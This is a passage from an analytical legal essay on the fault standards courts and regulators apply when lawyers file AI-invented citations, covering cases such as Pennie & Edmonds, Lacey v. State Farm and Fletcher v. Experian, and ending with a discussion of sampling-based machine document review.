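Inherent power comes from a court's need to control its own proceedings, and no rule or statute sets its limits. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), which the New York City Bar Association (2023) quotes, the Supreme Court allowed judges to use this power to award legal fees against a party who has acted "in bad faith, vexatiously, wantonly, or for oppressive reasons". It is less clear whether lesser sanctions also require bad faith. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting in *Chambers*, thought a court must be able to dismiss a case when a lawyer negligently misses the trial. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, lets judges sanction a lawyer for negligently returning late to a hearing, but requires bad faith for what the lawyer does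 on a client's behalf, such as filing a brief.

### When the judge starts the proceedings

Rodriguez found that in most cases about AI citations, the judge notices the problem and orders the lawyer to explain it. The safe harbour does not apply to these "show-cause" orders, and federal appeals courts disagree about how much fault Rule 11 requires when a judge issues one.

The disagreement arose from the rule's history. From 1938 to 1983 courts sanctioned lawyers only for acting in bad faith, and rarely even then. The 1983 version required a reasonable inquiry and made sanctions mandatory, and critics complained that it discouraged novel arguments. The 1993 version made sanctions optional and added the safe harbour. The drafting committee explained in a note that orders judges issued on their own initiative did not need a safe harbour because such orders would ordinarily concern conduct "akin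 to a contempt of court".

Courts have treated that note in three ways. Most courts ignore it when deciding whether a lawyer broke the rule, and ask what a reasonable lawyer would have done. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt. The Second Circuit requires subjective bad faith, at least where the lawyer can no longer withdraw the filing.

The Second Circuit adopted its test in a trademark case about pasta sauce. The defendants claimed they had used their label since 1993, and produced a label and a printer's invoice to prove it, but the label carried a bar code that did not exist until at least 1998. A new law firm, Pennie & Edmonds, took over the defence and questioned the client, who said he had submitted the wrong label by mistake and that the printer had reconstructed the invoice without telling him. The printer's lawyer then told the firm that the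 printer had done no business with the defendants in that period. The client insisted he was telling the truth, and the firm filed his affidavit.

The trial judge ruled against the defendants and sanctioned the firm on his own initiative. He accepted that it had acted in good faith, but held that it could not reasonably have believed its client. Two of the three appeal judges cancelled the sanction. Newman (2003), writing for the majority in *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP*, argued that courts can fairly punish unreasonable filings under Rule 11 only because the safe harbour gives lawyers a chance to reconsider. Without that chance, cautious lawyers would hold back evidence they honestly believed, fearing that a judge would later find their belief unreasonable. Newman thought it better to let doubtful evidence in and have the other side test it by cross-examination. He also relied on the committee's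 comparison with contempt, because contempt by a lawyer acting for a client already required bad faith.

Judge Stefan Underhill dissented. Rule 11 sets out the lawyer's duty in one subsection and the procedure for sanctions in another, and he thought a difference in procedure could not change the duty. He read the committee's note as a prediction that judges would start proceedings only in serious cases. Surveys supported him. In one, 69 per cent of judges had issued no orders starting proceedings in the previous year. The committee had also said it wanted to eliminate the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse for frivolous arguments. Underhill warned that the majority's test would encourage lawyers to investigate less.

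Underhill has the better reading of the text, since the rule does not mention two states of mind. Newman's practical argument is reasonable for doubtful testimony, such as a client's story about a label, because a jury can decide whether to believe it. The argument is weak for doubtful citations, because cross-examination cannot test a court decision that does not exist. The courts lose nothing if fear of sanctions makes a lawyer leave out a case she cannot find. A better reason for caution is that a judge who starts sanctions proceedings acts as accuser, fact-finder and sentencer, as Castel acknowledged.

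The "akin to contempt" test is less clear. Underhill pointed out that the Fourth and Ninth Circuits had not required bad faith, and had said only that courts should apply the ordinary standard with extra care or "particular stringency". The Eleventh Circuit adopted the phrase in *Kaplan v. DaimlerChrysler* (2003) without deciding whether it requires bad faith. The test may therefore be closest to gross negligence.

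Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11 so that one objective standard of reasonableness applies whoever starts the sanctions proceedings. The bad-faith test lets some careless lawyers go unpunished. In *United States v. Cohen* (2024), for example, a New York judge thought a lawyer who cited three invented cases was negligent, perhaps grossly so, but imposed no sanction because he did not find bad faith. Rodriguez would also remove invented authorities from the safe harbour and let judges award legal fees without a motion from the other side. In the cases Rodriguez collected, fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, while one fee award came to $85,567.75.

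The single standard seems right for citations, because checking that a case exists takes minutes and needs little judgment. But the amendment would cover every paper filed in a federal trial court, including affidavits like the one in the pasta sauce case, and Newman's worry has some merit for those. A narrower amendment could apply the objective standard only to whether cited authorities exist and contain the words quoted from them.

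### One lawyer under three tests

The three tests lead to different results for the lawyer described earlier, who files nine citations unchecked, knowing her AI tool invents about one in twenty. Suppose she files them in a federal trial court and one is fake. The judge cannot find it and issues a show-cause order before ruling on the motion. She admits the mistake and withdraws the citation the same day.

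A court that asks what a reasonable lawyer would have done would find that she broke Rule 11. The tool's origin with a reputable legal publisher would not help her. In *Flowz Digital v. Dalal* (2025), which Rodriguez describes, a lawyer trusted the AI service of LexisNexis, a large legal research company. The judge held that using such a tool in good faith was no excuse, and fined him. Because she admitted her mistake quickly, she would probably receive only a small penalty or a warning.

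Under the "akin to contempt" test, a judge could reasonably decide either way. She knew the risk and checked nothing, which is serious, but only one citation was false and she corrected it at once.

She would probably escape sanctions under the bad-faith test, because she believed that each case was real and told the truth when asked. But in *Mata*, Castel treated a complete failure to inquire as bad faith, and she made no inquiry. *Pennie & Edmonds* also left open whether bad faith is necessary when the lawyer can still withdraw the paper, as she could, though Castel read a later Second Circuit decision as requiring it in such a case.

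Now suppose she searches for the case after receiving the order, finds nothing, and tells the judge that it is unpublished. She would lose under all three tests, as Schwartz did. The choice of test therefore matters most for careless lawyers who admit their mistake.

### Fletcher v. Experian

In the Fifth Circuit case about section 1927, Shawn Jaffer, the lawyer who had sued on false allegations, was appealing against sanctions of about $33,000. His colleague Heather Hersh signed the reply brief, which contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Most of the cases it cited were real. The brief stated that one of them had reversed a sanctions award, when it had upheld one. Elrod notes that AI errors now often take this form, which is harder to spot than a fake case because the citation leads to a genuine decision.

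Hersh told the judges that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". They did not believe her and sent her a list of questions. She then named several well-known legal databases. The judges looked up the databases' summaries of the cases she had cited and found none of the false quotations. Two of the other sources she named were generative AI products. She did not admit using AI until the judges asked her directly, and then said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten long paragraphs. The judges concluded that AI had written most or all of the brief and that she had checked none of it.

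The court ordered her to pay $2,500 under appellate Rule 46 and its inherent power, and said it would probably have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. It noted that in 2025 another judge had found that she "acted recklessly" in a different case but had not fined her.

Elrod also wrote that if ignorance of the risks of using AI without checking its output had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". She pointed to years of news stories, training courses and judicial warnings. By then a public database listed 239 American cases in which lawyers had filed AI hallucinations. The Fifth Circuit had considered requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-generated text, but decided in 2024 that the existing rules were enough.

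That statement brings *Fletcher* close to the objective recklessness of *Safeco*, since it treats the risk as too obvious to miss. But Elrod did not say that Hersh was reckless in failing to check, and did not need to, because Rule 46 covers any conduct unbecoming a lawyer. The clearest finding of fault in *Fletcher* concerns Hersh's answers to the court, which made her position much worse, as the lawyers' later statements did in *Mata* and the English contempt cases.

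### Recklessness or negligence

Other American judges have said that failing to check is itself worse than negligence. The evidence for that view varies from case to case.

The strongest evidence is in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from a federal trial court in Alabama. A lawyer at a large firm used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions a colleague had drafted, and nobody checked them. The firm had warned its lawyers about AI and had a policy restricting its use. The motions concerned discovery, which Rule 11 does not cover, so Judge Anna Manasco had to rely mainly on the court's inherent power. She treated the filing of unchecked citations as "tantamount to bad faith", publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. A lawyer who ignores a specific warning from his firm has very probably seen the risk, so he can fairly be called reckless even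 in the subjective sense. The word is less obviously fair to a colleague who trusted him. "Tantamount" also leaves some doubt about whether Manasco found bad faith or something she thought deserved the same treatment.

In *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines, Inc* (2026), the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer who represented herself. Kusmin Amarsingh had sued Frontier for $15 million after it left her off an overbooked flight. She lost and appealed with a brief that cited seven cases invented by ChatGPT, and she admitted that she had checked none of them. Under Rule 38, the judges ask whether a lawyer's conduct, "viewed objectively", shows intentional or reckless disregard of her duties to the court. They held that Amarsingh had been reckless because she had completely failed to confirm that her cases existed, and they ordered her to pay Frontier $1,000. Quoting *Johnson*, the court called referral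 "a bare minimum" and sent its ruling to the disciplinary authority in Maryland, where she was licensed.

The Tenth Circuit did not ask whether Amarsingh knew that ChatGPT could invent cases, and its objective test did not require it to. It also said little about how large or obvious the risk was, which is what distinguishes recklessness from negligence under *Safeco*. It could easily have argued that the risk was obvious, because she filed her brief in January 2025, about nineteen months after *Mata*. Yet it reduced her penalty partly because lawyers' use of AI was still new then. If the technology was new enough to excuse some of her conduct, the risk was less obvious and the finding of recklessness is weaker. The order is not binding precedent, so later judges can take a different view.

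In *Fivehouse*, Judge Robert Numbers went further and called a failure to check knowing and intentional. Rudy Renfer, a government lawyer with thirty years' experience, filed a brief with invented quotations in a dispute about drug coverage under a military health programme. He first blamed a clerical error and said he had filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing in March 2026 he read out an apology that did not mention AI. He admitted using it only when the judge took him through the errors. He said he had accidentally saved another document over his draft, "panicked" and used AI to catch up. The judge did not believe that account either, because Renfer still had more than a week before the deadline.

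The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina reasoned that Renfer had intentionally used AI and intentionally filed the result, and so had "intentionally submitted a brief containing false materials". It added that people are responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, and that invented authority is now a foreseeable consequence of using AI for legal work.

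This reasoning treats negligence as knowledge. A person can post a letter on purpose without knowing that the address is wrong. Renfer could have foreseen the false quotations, so he was negligent not to check, and reckless if he was aware of the risk. Neither negligence nor recklessness by itself amounts to knowledge under the Model Penal Code.

Numbers gave two further reasons. One was that excusing lawyers who fail to check would encourage them to use AI irresponsibly. That is a good argument for punishing negligence, but it does not show what Renfer knew. The other was Renfer's lack of candour, which is real but not strong evidence of his state of mind. A lawyer who knew all along that his quotations were false would hide how he had produced them, but so would one who discovered his carelessness later and was ashamed of it. Numbers did not need the finding of knowledge, because he held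 separately that Renfer's misrepresentations amounted to bad faith, which would have supported the sanction.

If courts treat every unchecked brief as a knowing falsehood, the finding no longer distinguishes a careless lawyer from a dishonest one, and only the penalty can do so. Judge Numbers did use the penalty to distinguish them. He publicly reprimanded Renfer, and would have gone further if Renfer had not already lost his job. He contrasted Renfer with a federal public defender in the same district who had reported, on her own initiative, that her sentencing memorandum contained invented cases. The court let her file a corrected version.

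## Professional discipline and work passed along a chain

Several people usually handle a document before it reaches a court, and each can assume that someone else has checked it. A sanctions order mostly deals with the filing. Professional regulators can also examine how a lawyer supervised colleagues, and can suspend or disbar the lawyer.

### Who knew what in Lacey

*Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a ruling from the federal trial court for central California, traces such a chain almost hour by hour. Jackie Lacey had sued her insurer, which was withholding documents it said were legally privileged. The court appointed a retired magistrate judge, Michael Wilner, as special master, an outsider who decides part of a case on the court's behalf. He asked both sides for short briefs on whether he should inspect the documents himself.

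Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a different trial. He put together an outline using Google's Gemini and the AI features of two legal research products, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. On 9 April 2025 he emailed it to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy, a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He didn't tell them he had used AI, and they didn't ask.

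Vahedy turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not Copeland's, because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. Keech commented on the general argument and assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland said his firm would finalise and file the brief, and assumed that someone had already checked the citations.

Suppose each of three lawyers would catch nine in ten fake citations by looking them up. If all three check and their mistakes are independent, one fake in a thousand gets through, but every fake gets through if each lawyer leaves the checking to the others.

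The lawyers submitted the brief at about noon on 14 April. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. At about four o'clock Wilner emailed the lawyers to say that he could not find one of the cases, or a long quotation from another. Two hours later he received a corrected version, which dealt with those two problems but left about half a dozen other AI errors. The correction was also careless, because a sentence about the attitude of California courts now cited a decision of the Arizona Supreme Court.

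Vahedy wrote in his covering email that the two references had been "inadvertently included". Wilner wrote in his order that K&L Gates re-submitted the brief, but Keech swore that Copeland filed it. Wilner learned about the use of AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

Copeland knew the most. He swore that he had already read the State Bar of California's guidance on AI and understood that he had to double-check sources, so he was aware of the risk when he sent the outline. His belief that colleagues would check it counts only slightly against a finding of recklessness, since he had given them no reason to look harder than usual. Keech and Vahedy were at most negligent until Wilner's email arrived, after which they knew the research had a problem. Keech accepted that it was "obvious" that the citation check had failed somewhere, but he was confident that the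 problem was limited to the two items Wilner had found.

Wilner instead judged the lawyers as a group, holding that they had "collectively acted in a manner that was tantamount to bad faith". In California's federal courts, that standard covers recklessness combined with something more, such as an improper purpose. He found that three failings together amounted to recklessness: using AI without disclosing it, failing to check the first brief, and filing the second, which he thought was perhaps the worst. The improper purpose was to influence his analysis of the privilege dispute.

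That last step is weak. Every brief is meant to influence a judge, so on this reasoning any reckless brief would be in bad faith and the extra requirement would add nothing. The collective finding also did not settle which lawyers had been reckless. A disciplinary tribunal would have had to decide that, because it judges each lawyer on his own conduct.

Wilner struck out Lacey's supplemental briefs and refused the disclosure she wanted. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalise any individual lawyer, because their admissions had been "full, fair, and sincere" and he regarded the affair as a "collective debacle". Either firm could have been made to pay the whole sum, which gives co-counsel a good reason to check each other's work. The disclosure ruling is harder to accept, because it penalised Lacey,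 who Wilner agreed was not at fault. The invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in one of his orders, so he thought strong deterrence was necessary.

K&L Gates already had an AI policy that blocked its lawyers from using tools such as CoCounsel until they had completed training, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. The policy did nothing about research done with AI that arrived by email from another firm.

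### The rules on delegated work

Each US state adapts its own binding rules from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. In England, the Bar Standards Board (BSB) regulates barristers and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors. The High Court set out the main English rules in *Ayinde*.

| Rule | Duty | Fault it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.1 | Represent clients competently, with reasonable thoroughness and preparation | Lack of competence, whatever the lawyer was thinking |
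| Model Rule 3.3 | Do not make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or leave one uncorrected | Knowledge |
| Model Rule 5.1 | Partners and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that other lawyers follow the rules | Lack of reasonable care |
| Model Rule 5.3 | The same for help from people who are not lawyers, inside or outside the firm | Lack of reasonable care |
| BSB rules C3.1 and C9.1 | Do not mislead the court | Knowledge or recklessness |
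| BSB rule C18 | Provide a competent standard of work | Lack of competence |
| SRA rule 1.4 | Do not mislead the court, including by omission | The rule names no state of mind |
| SRA rule 3.2 | Provide a competent service | Lack of competence |
| SRA rule 3.5 | Remain accountable for work that others do on your behalf | The rule names no state of mind |

A lawyer who files an invented case believing it is real breaks Model Rule 1.1 but not Rule 3.3, which requires actual knowledge. If a judge or opponent then shows her that the case does not exist and she leaves it uncorrected, she knowingly breaks Rule 3.3. The Lacey lawyers withdrew the two faulty items they knew about, so if they believed the rest of the brief was sound, they may never have broken Rule 3.3.

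States can also change the degree of fault required for a breach. Under California's version of Rule 1.1, a lawyer's incompetence is a breach only if it is intentional, reckless, grossly negligent or repeated. A single act of ordinary negligence is not enough, so Vahedy's failure to check the outline would probably not have breached the rule.

Under Rules 5.1 and 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for someone else's misconduct only if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or, as a partner or supervisor, learned of it in time to limit the damage and took no reasonable action. These rules cover the supervision of junior people, such as associates by partners and paralegals by lawyers. They did not make Vahedy responsible for supervising Copeland, who called himself the most senior lawyer on the team. Any duty Vahedy had to check Copeland's cases came from the general duty of competence.

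The BSB's rule against misleading the court is broader than Rule 3.3 because recklessness is enough to breach it. The BSB's guidance defines recklessness as not caring whether something is true or false. Mr Justice Ritchie's finding about Sarah Forey's fake cases is very close to that definition. A disciplinary tribunal only has to find that misconduct is more likely than not, which is a lower standard of proof than contempt requires.

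None of these rules specifies how much checking a lawyer must do. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which explains how the Model Rules apply to generative AI, the American Bar Association's ethics committee said that the necessary review depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to check less when she uses a specialist legal tool that has proved reliable in her experience, or when she only wants ideas. Before she submits anything to a court, she must review the output, including the citations, and correct any errors.

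This is sensible for one lawyer working alone, but the task can change as a document passes from person to person. Copeland's outline was a set of notes for colleagues, which might have needed only light review. Vahedy then copied from it into a court filing, and by then the only person who knew it needed closer checking had passed it on. A lawyer in Copeland's position should check each citation before sending the outline or mark the ones he has not checked. Wilner made a similar point when he wrote that concealing the outline's origins had put the other lawyers "in harm's way".

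### AI as a junior colleague

Lawyers often compare AI to a junior colleague, as the High Court of Justice did in *Ayinde*. The comparison explains why delegation does not transfer responsibility, since a partner who signs a brief cannot blame a trainee or a chatbot for it. It also explains why the amount of checking varies. A sensible partner checks a new trainee's work more closely than that of someone who has been reliable for years.

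But taken literally, the comparison would excuse some of the conduct that courts punish. Partners do not look up every case a trusted associate cites, and few people would call that negligent. They rely on the associate's honesty and her fear of losing her career. An associate almost never invents a case, because that would take deliberate fraud, but a language model can do so without intent and present the invented case as confidently as a real one. Partners also tend to get more warning from an associate, who often writes hesitantly when her research is thin or admits that the point needs another look.

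A partner can also ask a junior where she found a case and expect a useful answer. In *Mata*, Steven Schwartz questioned ChatGPT about a case, but its answer could not serve as verification.

Responsibility also differs when a lawyer delegates to software instead of a junior lawyer. A junior lawyer has professional duties of her own and a licence to lose, so she and her supervisor both have reason to worry about a false citation. With software, only the supervising lawyer does. The title of Rule 5.3 changed from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance" in 2012, which makes the rule easier to apply to technology, but its text still refers to a person whose conduct a lawyer must supervise. A model cannot commit misconduct, so the part of the rule that makes lawyers answer for an assistant's misconduct hardly applies, which leaves the lawyer's own duty to take care.

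The comparison also assumes that errors travel upwards, from an inexperienced person to a senior one who can catch them. In *Lacey* the false research came from the most senior lawyer and went down to an associate who trusted him. In *Al-Haroun* it came from the client. Haringey Law Centre relied on Forey as its specialist and did not normally check citations from barristers. It had not occurred to Victor Amadigwe, who ran the centre, that a barrister would cite cases that did not exist. He has since told his staff to check every citation a barrister supplies.

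A better comparison may be an anonymous note left in the file. It might be excellent, and a lawyer can use it to find the law, but she has no basis for trusting a case it cites until she has read the case.

### What regulators have decided

*People v. Crabill* (2023) was one of the earliest disciplinary decisions about a lawyer's use of AI. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, used ChatGPT to find cases for a motion and did not check them. He discovered before the hearing that they were false but said nothing, and when the judge questioned them he blamed a legal intern. He later admitted what he had done. Colorado's presiding disciplinary judge approved a suspension of a year and a day, of which Crabill had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation. His breaches included dishonesty, knowingly making a false statement to a court, and incompetence, which is the only one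 of the three that covers his failure to check the cases.

A solicitor in Victoria, Australia, was disciplined although he had not lied. He gave a family court a list of cases that his legal software had generated, without verifying them. In August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board barred him from running his own practice or handling clients' money, and required him to work under supervision for two years. Supervision fits the fault well, because another lawyer now has to check his work.

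The most severe decision is an English one, *Solicitors Regulation Authority Ltd v Abhishek Kumar* (2026), the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's first case about a lawyer's use of AI in legal proceedings. Kumar, a registered foreign lawyer who specialised in immigration, had been convicted of employing a client he knew had no right to work. When the SRA brought proceedings over the conviction, he represented himself and filed an AI-assisted defence. The SRA's barrister found errors in it on 8 April 2026, and the SRA referred Kumar to *Ayinde*. His reply the next day, meant to correct the errors, was also AI-assisted and contained more of them.

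Most of the authorities were real cases, but they had wrong references or did not support Kumar's arguments. The SRA did not allege dishonesty. He described his conduct as "technological negligence", and elsewhere as recklessness caused by exhaustion and illness. The tribunal found that he had misled it and the SRA and had acted without integrity, and struck him off.

The tribunal thought Kumar had started using AI "without giving any proper thought to the consequences". That describes a failure to notice a risk, which is negligence or, at most, objective recklessness. He received a specific warning before he wrote the second document. The tribunal gave "very substantial weight" to his repeating the errors after that warning, and rated his culpability as very high because of it.

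The tribunal also held against him his claim that he had believed AI was a "lawful drafting aid", which it saw as a lack of insight. This seems unfair, because AI is a lawful drafting aid, and his mistake was failing to check what it produced. The tribunal was more convincing when it said that the same problem could arise with a search engine, or with another person's work for which a solicitor was ultimately responsible. It also accepted that not every mistake is misconduct, and did not consider typing errors in citations serious enough to qualify.

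The Lacey lawyers also responded to a warning with a correction full of further errors, yet none of them personally paid anything under Wilner's order. The outcomes differed partly because Wilner was protecting one case, while the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal was deciding who should hold a licence. The Lacey lawyers also made full admissions, and most had not known that AI was involved, whereas Kumar knew how he had produced both documents. The tribunal said it would have struck him off for the AI misconduct alone, but its decision did not depend on that view, since it thought the conviction was enough by itself. A lawyer with a clean record and a single uncorrected brief could reasonably hope for a lighter sanction.

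Regulators have many more cases to decide. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator*. Two of the solicitors facing investigation were at different points in the chain. Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) reports that Tahir Mohammed drafted an application with false or irrelevant cases, while Zubair Rasheed signed a claim form. Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations* describes a judge's referral of a firm and two of its solicitors.

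Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in a 2026 Delaware ruling, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, who was last in the chain, was local counsel, a lawyer admitted to a particular court who works there with lawyers from elsewhere. He said that he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. The lack of time reduced his penalty but did not excuse the breach. That is probably right, since a complete excuse would reward lawyers for sending documents late.

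In *Al-Haroun*, the English judges were more lenient towards a barrister who had seen the client's false citations and not pointed them out. They did not refer him to the Bar Standards Board, because he had advised against the application and had not put the material before the court himself.

Neither regulator appears to have published a decision on Forey, Amadigwe or Abid Hussain, the solicitor who relied on his client's research. The High Court asked the BSB to consider whether Forey had told the truth, and whether her supervisors in chambers had followed the rules on training her and giving her suitable work. Forey said nobody checked her written work during the second six months of her training, but her chambers disputed her account of inadequate supervision. The judges asked the SRA to examine what Amadigwe did after the council's warning, and how he had satisfied himself that Forey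 was competent to take the case.

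## Machine review of documents and checking by sample

In large American lawsuits, lawyers routinely leave hundreds of thousands of documents unread because software has classified them as irrelevant. Judges have approved of this since 2012, although a lawyer can face sanctions for failing to look up a single case. Judges want to know whether the lawyers tested the software, usually by reading a random sample of the documents it rejected, but do not expect anyone to check its decisions one by one.

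The documents come from discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material that the other requests. A company may hold millions of emails, and paying lawyers to read them is expensive. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues) cites a case in which processing 322,524 documents and handing over about 24,000 of them cost $791,700, or roughly $33 for each document handed over.

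### Untested keywords

Lawyers first cut the reading down with keyword searches, which find fewer of the relevant documents than lawyers tend to think. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, describes a 1985 experiment in which experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a rail accident near San Francisco. They aimed to find at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents and believed they had, but on average they found 20 per cent.

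A keyword search can also let through documents that a party is entitled to withhold, mainly privileged ones such as confidential exchanges with a lawyer about legal advice. In *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, Judge Grimm (2008) had to decide what happens when such a search fails.

Creative Pipe had told the court that checking every document for privilege would take too long. It asked for a clawback agreement, which would have let it recover privileged documents it handed over by mistake. When the judge in charge of the timetable allowed four more months, Creative Pipe dropped the request and promised to review each document individually. Instead, its computer expert searched the text files for about 70 keywords chosen by one of the defendants and two lawyers. Everything the search did not flag apparently went to Victor Stanley, whose own lawyers spotted the privileged material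 and reported it.

Grimm weighed five factors: the precautions Creative Pipe had taken, the number of documents, how much they revealed, any delay in correcting the mistake, and the interests of justice. Creative Pipe had to prove that it had been careful, but failed. It did not disclose the keywords or show that the people who chose them knew how to design a search. No one had sampled the results either, though Grimm called sampling the "only prudent way" to test a keyword search. Creative Pipe lost any privilege in all 165 disputed documents through ordinary carelessness. Grimm did not find that it had acted dishonestly or had known the search was unreliable.

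Less than four months later, Congress enacted Federal Rule of Evidence 502. Under Rule 502(b), a party that accidentally discloses a privileged document in a federal case keeps the privilege if it took "reasonable steps" to prevent the disclosure and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. Under the official commentary, screening documents with advanced software may be enough, depending on the circumstances. Creative Pipe would probably still have lost, because it had no evidence that its search worked. Rule 502(d) offers stronger protection by letting a judge order in advance that disclosures in the case, even careless ones, will not waive privilege.

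### From training examples to testing

*Da Silva Moore* was the first judicial opinion to approve technology-assisted review, in which software predicts which documents are relevant. Five women had accused the advertising group Publicis and its subsidiary MSL of sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. Both sides accepted the technology in principle but disagreed about how to use it. The plan that Peck approved had five steps:

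1. **Training examples.** MSL's senior lawyers read a random sample of 2,399 emails and marked each one relevant or irrelevant. They added other examples that they had chosen by judgment or found with keywords, including about 4,000 documents from the plaintiffs' own search terms.
2. **Ranking.** The software worked out which features the relevant examples had in common, and gave every email a score from 0 to 100.
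3. **Correction.** In each of seven further rounds, the lawyers would read at least 500 more documents to see whether the software was still turning up new kinds of relevant material.
4. **Cut-off.** The lawyers would then choose a score below which they would not read the emails.
5. **Testing.** Finally, they would read a random sample of 2,399 rejected emails to find out what the software had missed.

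MSL agreed to show the plaintiffs every document its lawyers read to train and test the software, except privileged ones. The plaintiffs could therefore see whether MSL was training the software to miss evidence against the company.

The figure of 2,399 comes from a standard formula. To estimate a percentage to within two points, with 95 per cent confidence, a sample needs at most

1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,401

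documents, and very slightly fewer when the whole collection is three million. A collection ten times as large would need almost the same sample, which is why sampling is so attractive for big cases.

MSL had wanted to stop after the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, because reviewing them at $5 each would cost $200,000. Peck called this a "pig in a poke", since nobody yet knew how much evidence the lower-ranked documents contained. The plaintiffs objected to his rulings, but K&L Gates' *District Court Judge Adopts Orders Approving Use of Predictive Coding* reports that a district judge upheld them in April 2012.

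Peck did not think reading everything would be more accurate. He cited research in which human reviewers agreed with one another only about 70 to 75 per cent of the time, largely because they got tired or made mistakes. In another study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack, technology-assisted reviews did better than exhaustive human review, even though people read an average of only 1.9 per cent of the documents.

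### The duty of reasonable inquiry

Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer must sign every response to a discovery request. By signing, the lawyer certifies, after a "reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonably burdensome. Reasonable inquiry is a negligence standard, like the one in Rule 11. If a lawyer breaks Rule 26(g) without substantial justification, the judge must impose a sanction.

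The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* argued that MSL's lawyers also had to certify that they had produced everything. Peck replied that the words "complete and correct" in the rule apply only to the initial disclosures each side makes without a request. He added that no lawyer searching three million emails could honestly promise completeness, whatever the search method.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied "complete and correct" to document production as well, which looks like a misreading, but it agreed that the rule does not demand perfection. The case concerned the price of Acthar, a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. Mallinckrodt planned to search with keywords and did not want to sample the documents the keywords missed. The court ordered it to do so, holding that the sample was part of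 the reasonable inquiry a lawyer must make before signing. Mallinckrodt had complained about the cost but offered no evidence of it.

The judge in *Rockford* remarked that lawyers sometimes "would rather not know" what a search has missed. Choosing not to sample would not usually be wilful blindness under *Global-Tech*, because it is an omission rather than an active step to avoid knowledge. Rule 26(g) still covers a lawyer who makes that choice, because her inquiry can be unreasonable regardless of what she suspected.

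### What a sample shows

Suppose a system searches a company's files, finds 9,000 relevant documents and rejects 100,000 others. Lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 rejects and discover that 15 are relevant. The share of rejected documents that are in fact relevant is known as elusion:

15 ÷ 1,500 = 1 per cent

If the same rate holds for all 100,000 rejects, the system missed about 1,000 relevant documents. Recall is the share of all the relevant documents that the system found:

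9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 1,000) = 90 per cent

Another random sample would give a slightly different answer. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.5 percentage points

so the system probably missed between 500 and 1,500 documents, and recall is roughly between 86 and 95 per cent. This assumes that all 9,000 documents are really relevant and that the lawyers judged the sample correctly. If they overlooked five relevant documents in it, the estimate of recall should be 87 per cent instead of 90.

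At MSL's price of $5 a document, the sample costs $7,500. Reading all the rejects would cost $500,000, or about $500 for each relevant document recovered. The Hand formula would justify that expense only if the recovered documents were worth more than $500,000 to the case. But if the sample had contained 150 relevant documents instead of 15, recall would be only about 47 per cent, and it would be hard to call the search reasonable.

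Courts have not set a fixed threshold that a review must meet. Ahmadia and colleagues found that judges seldom explain what counts as an adequate review, and they cite a 2024 order that required the parties to disclose their recall but set no minimum. Peck also declined to set a figure in advance, because he wanted to see what the missed documents were and what it would cost to find more.

### Generative AI as the reviewer

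When lawyers use generative AI for document review, they describe in a prompt what counts as relevant, and a language model classifies each document without needing training examples. The federal trial court for northern California dealt with this technology or older versions of machine review three times in the summer of 2026.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn* was an antitrust claim by subscribers to LinkedIn's premium service. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, explain that LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 searches and let a tool called Relativity aiR make the final decisions about relevance. People checked samples of each type of decision. In *Da Silva Moore*, lawyers would still have read the documents above the cut-off, but LinkedIn relied on the tool both to select documents and to reject them.

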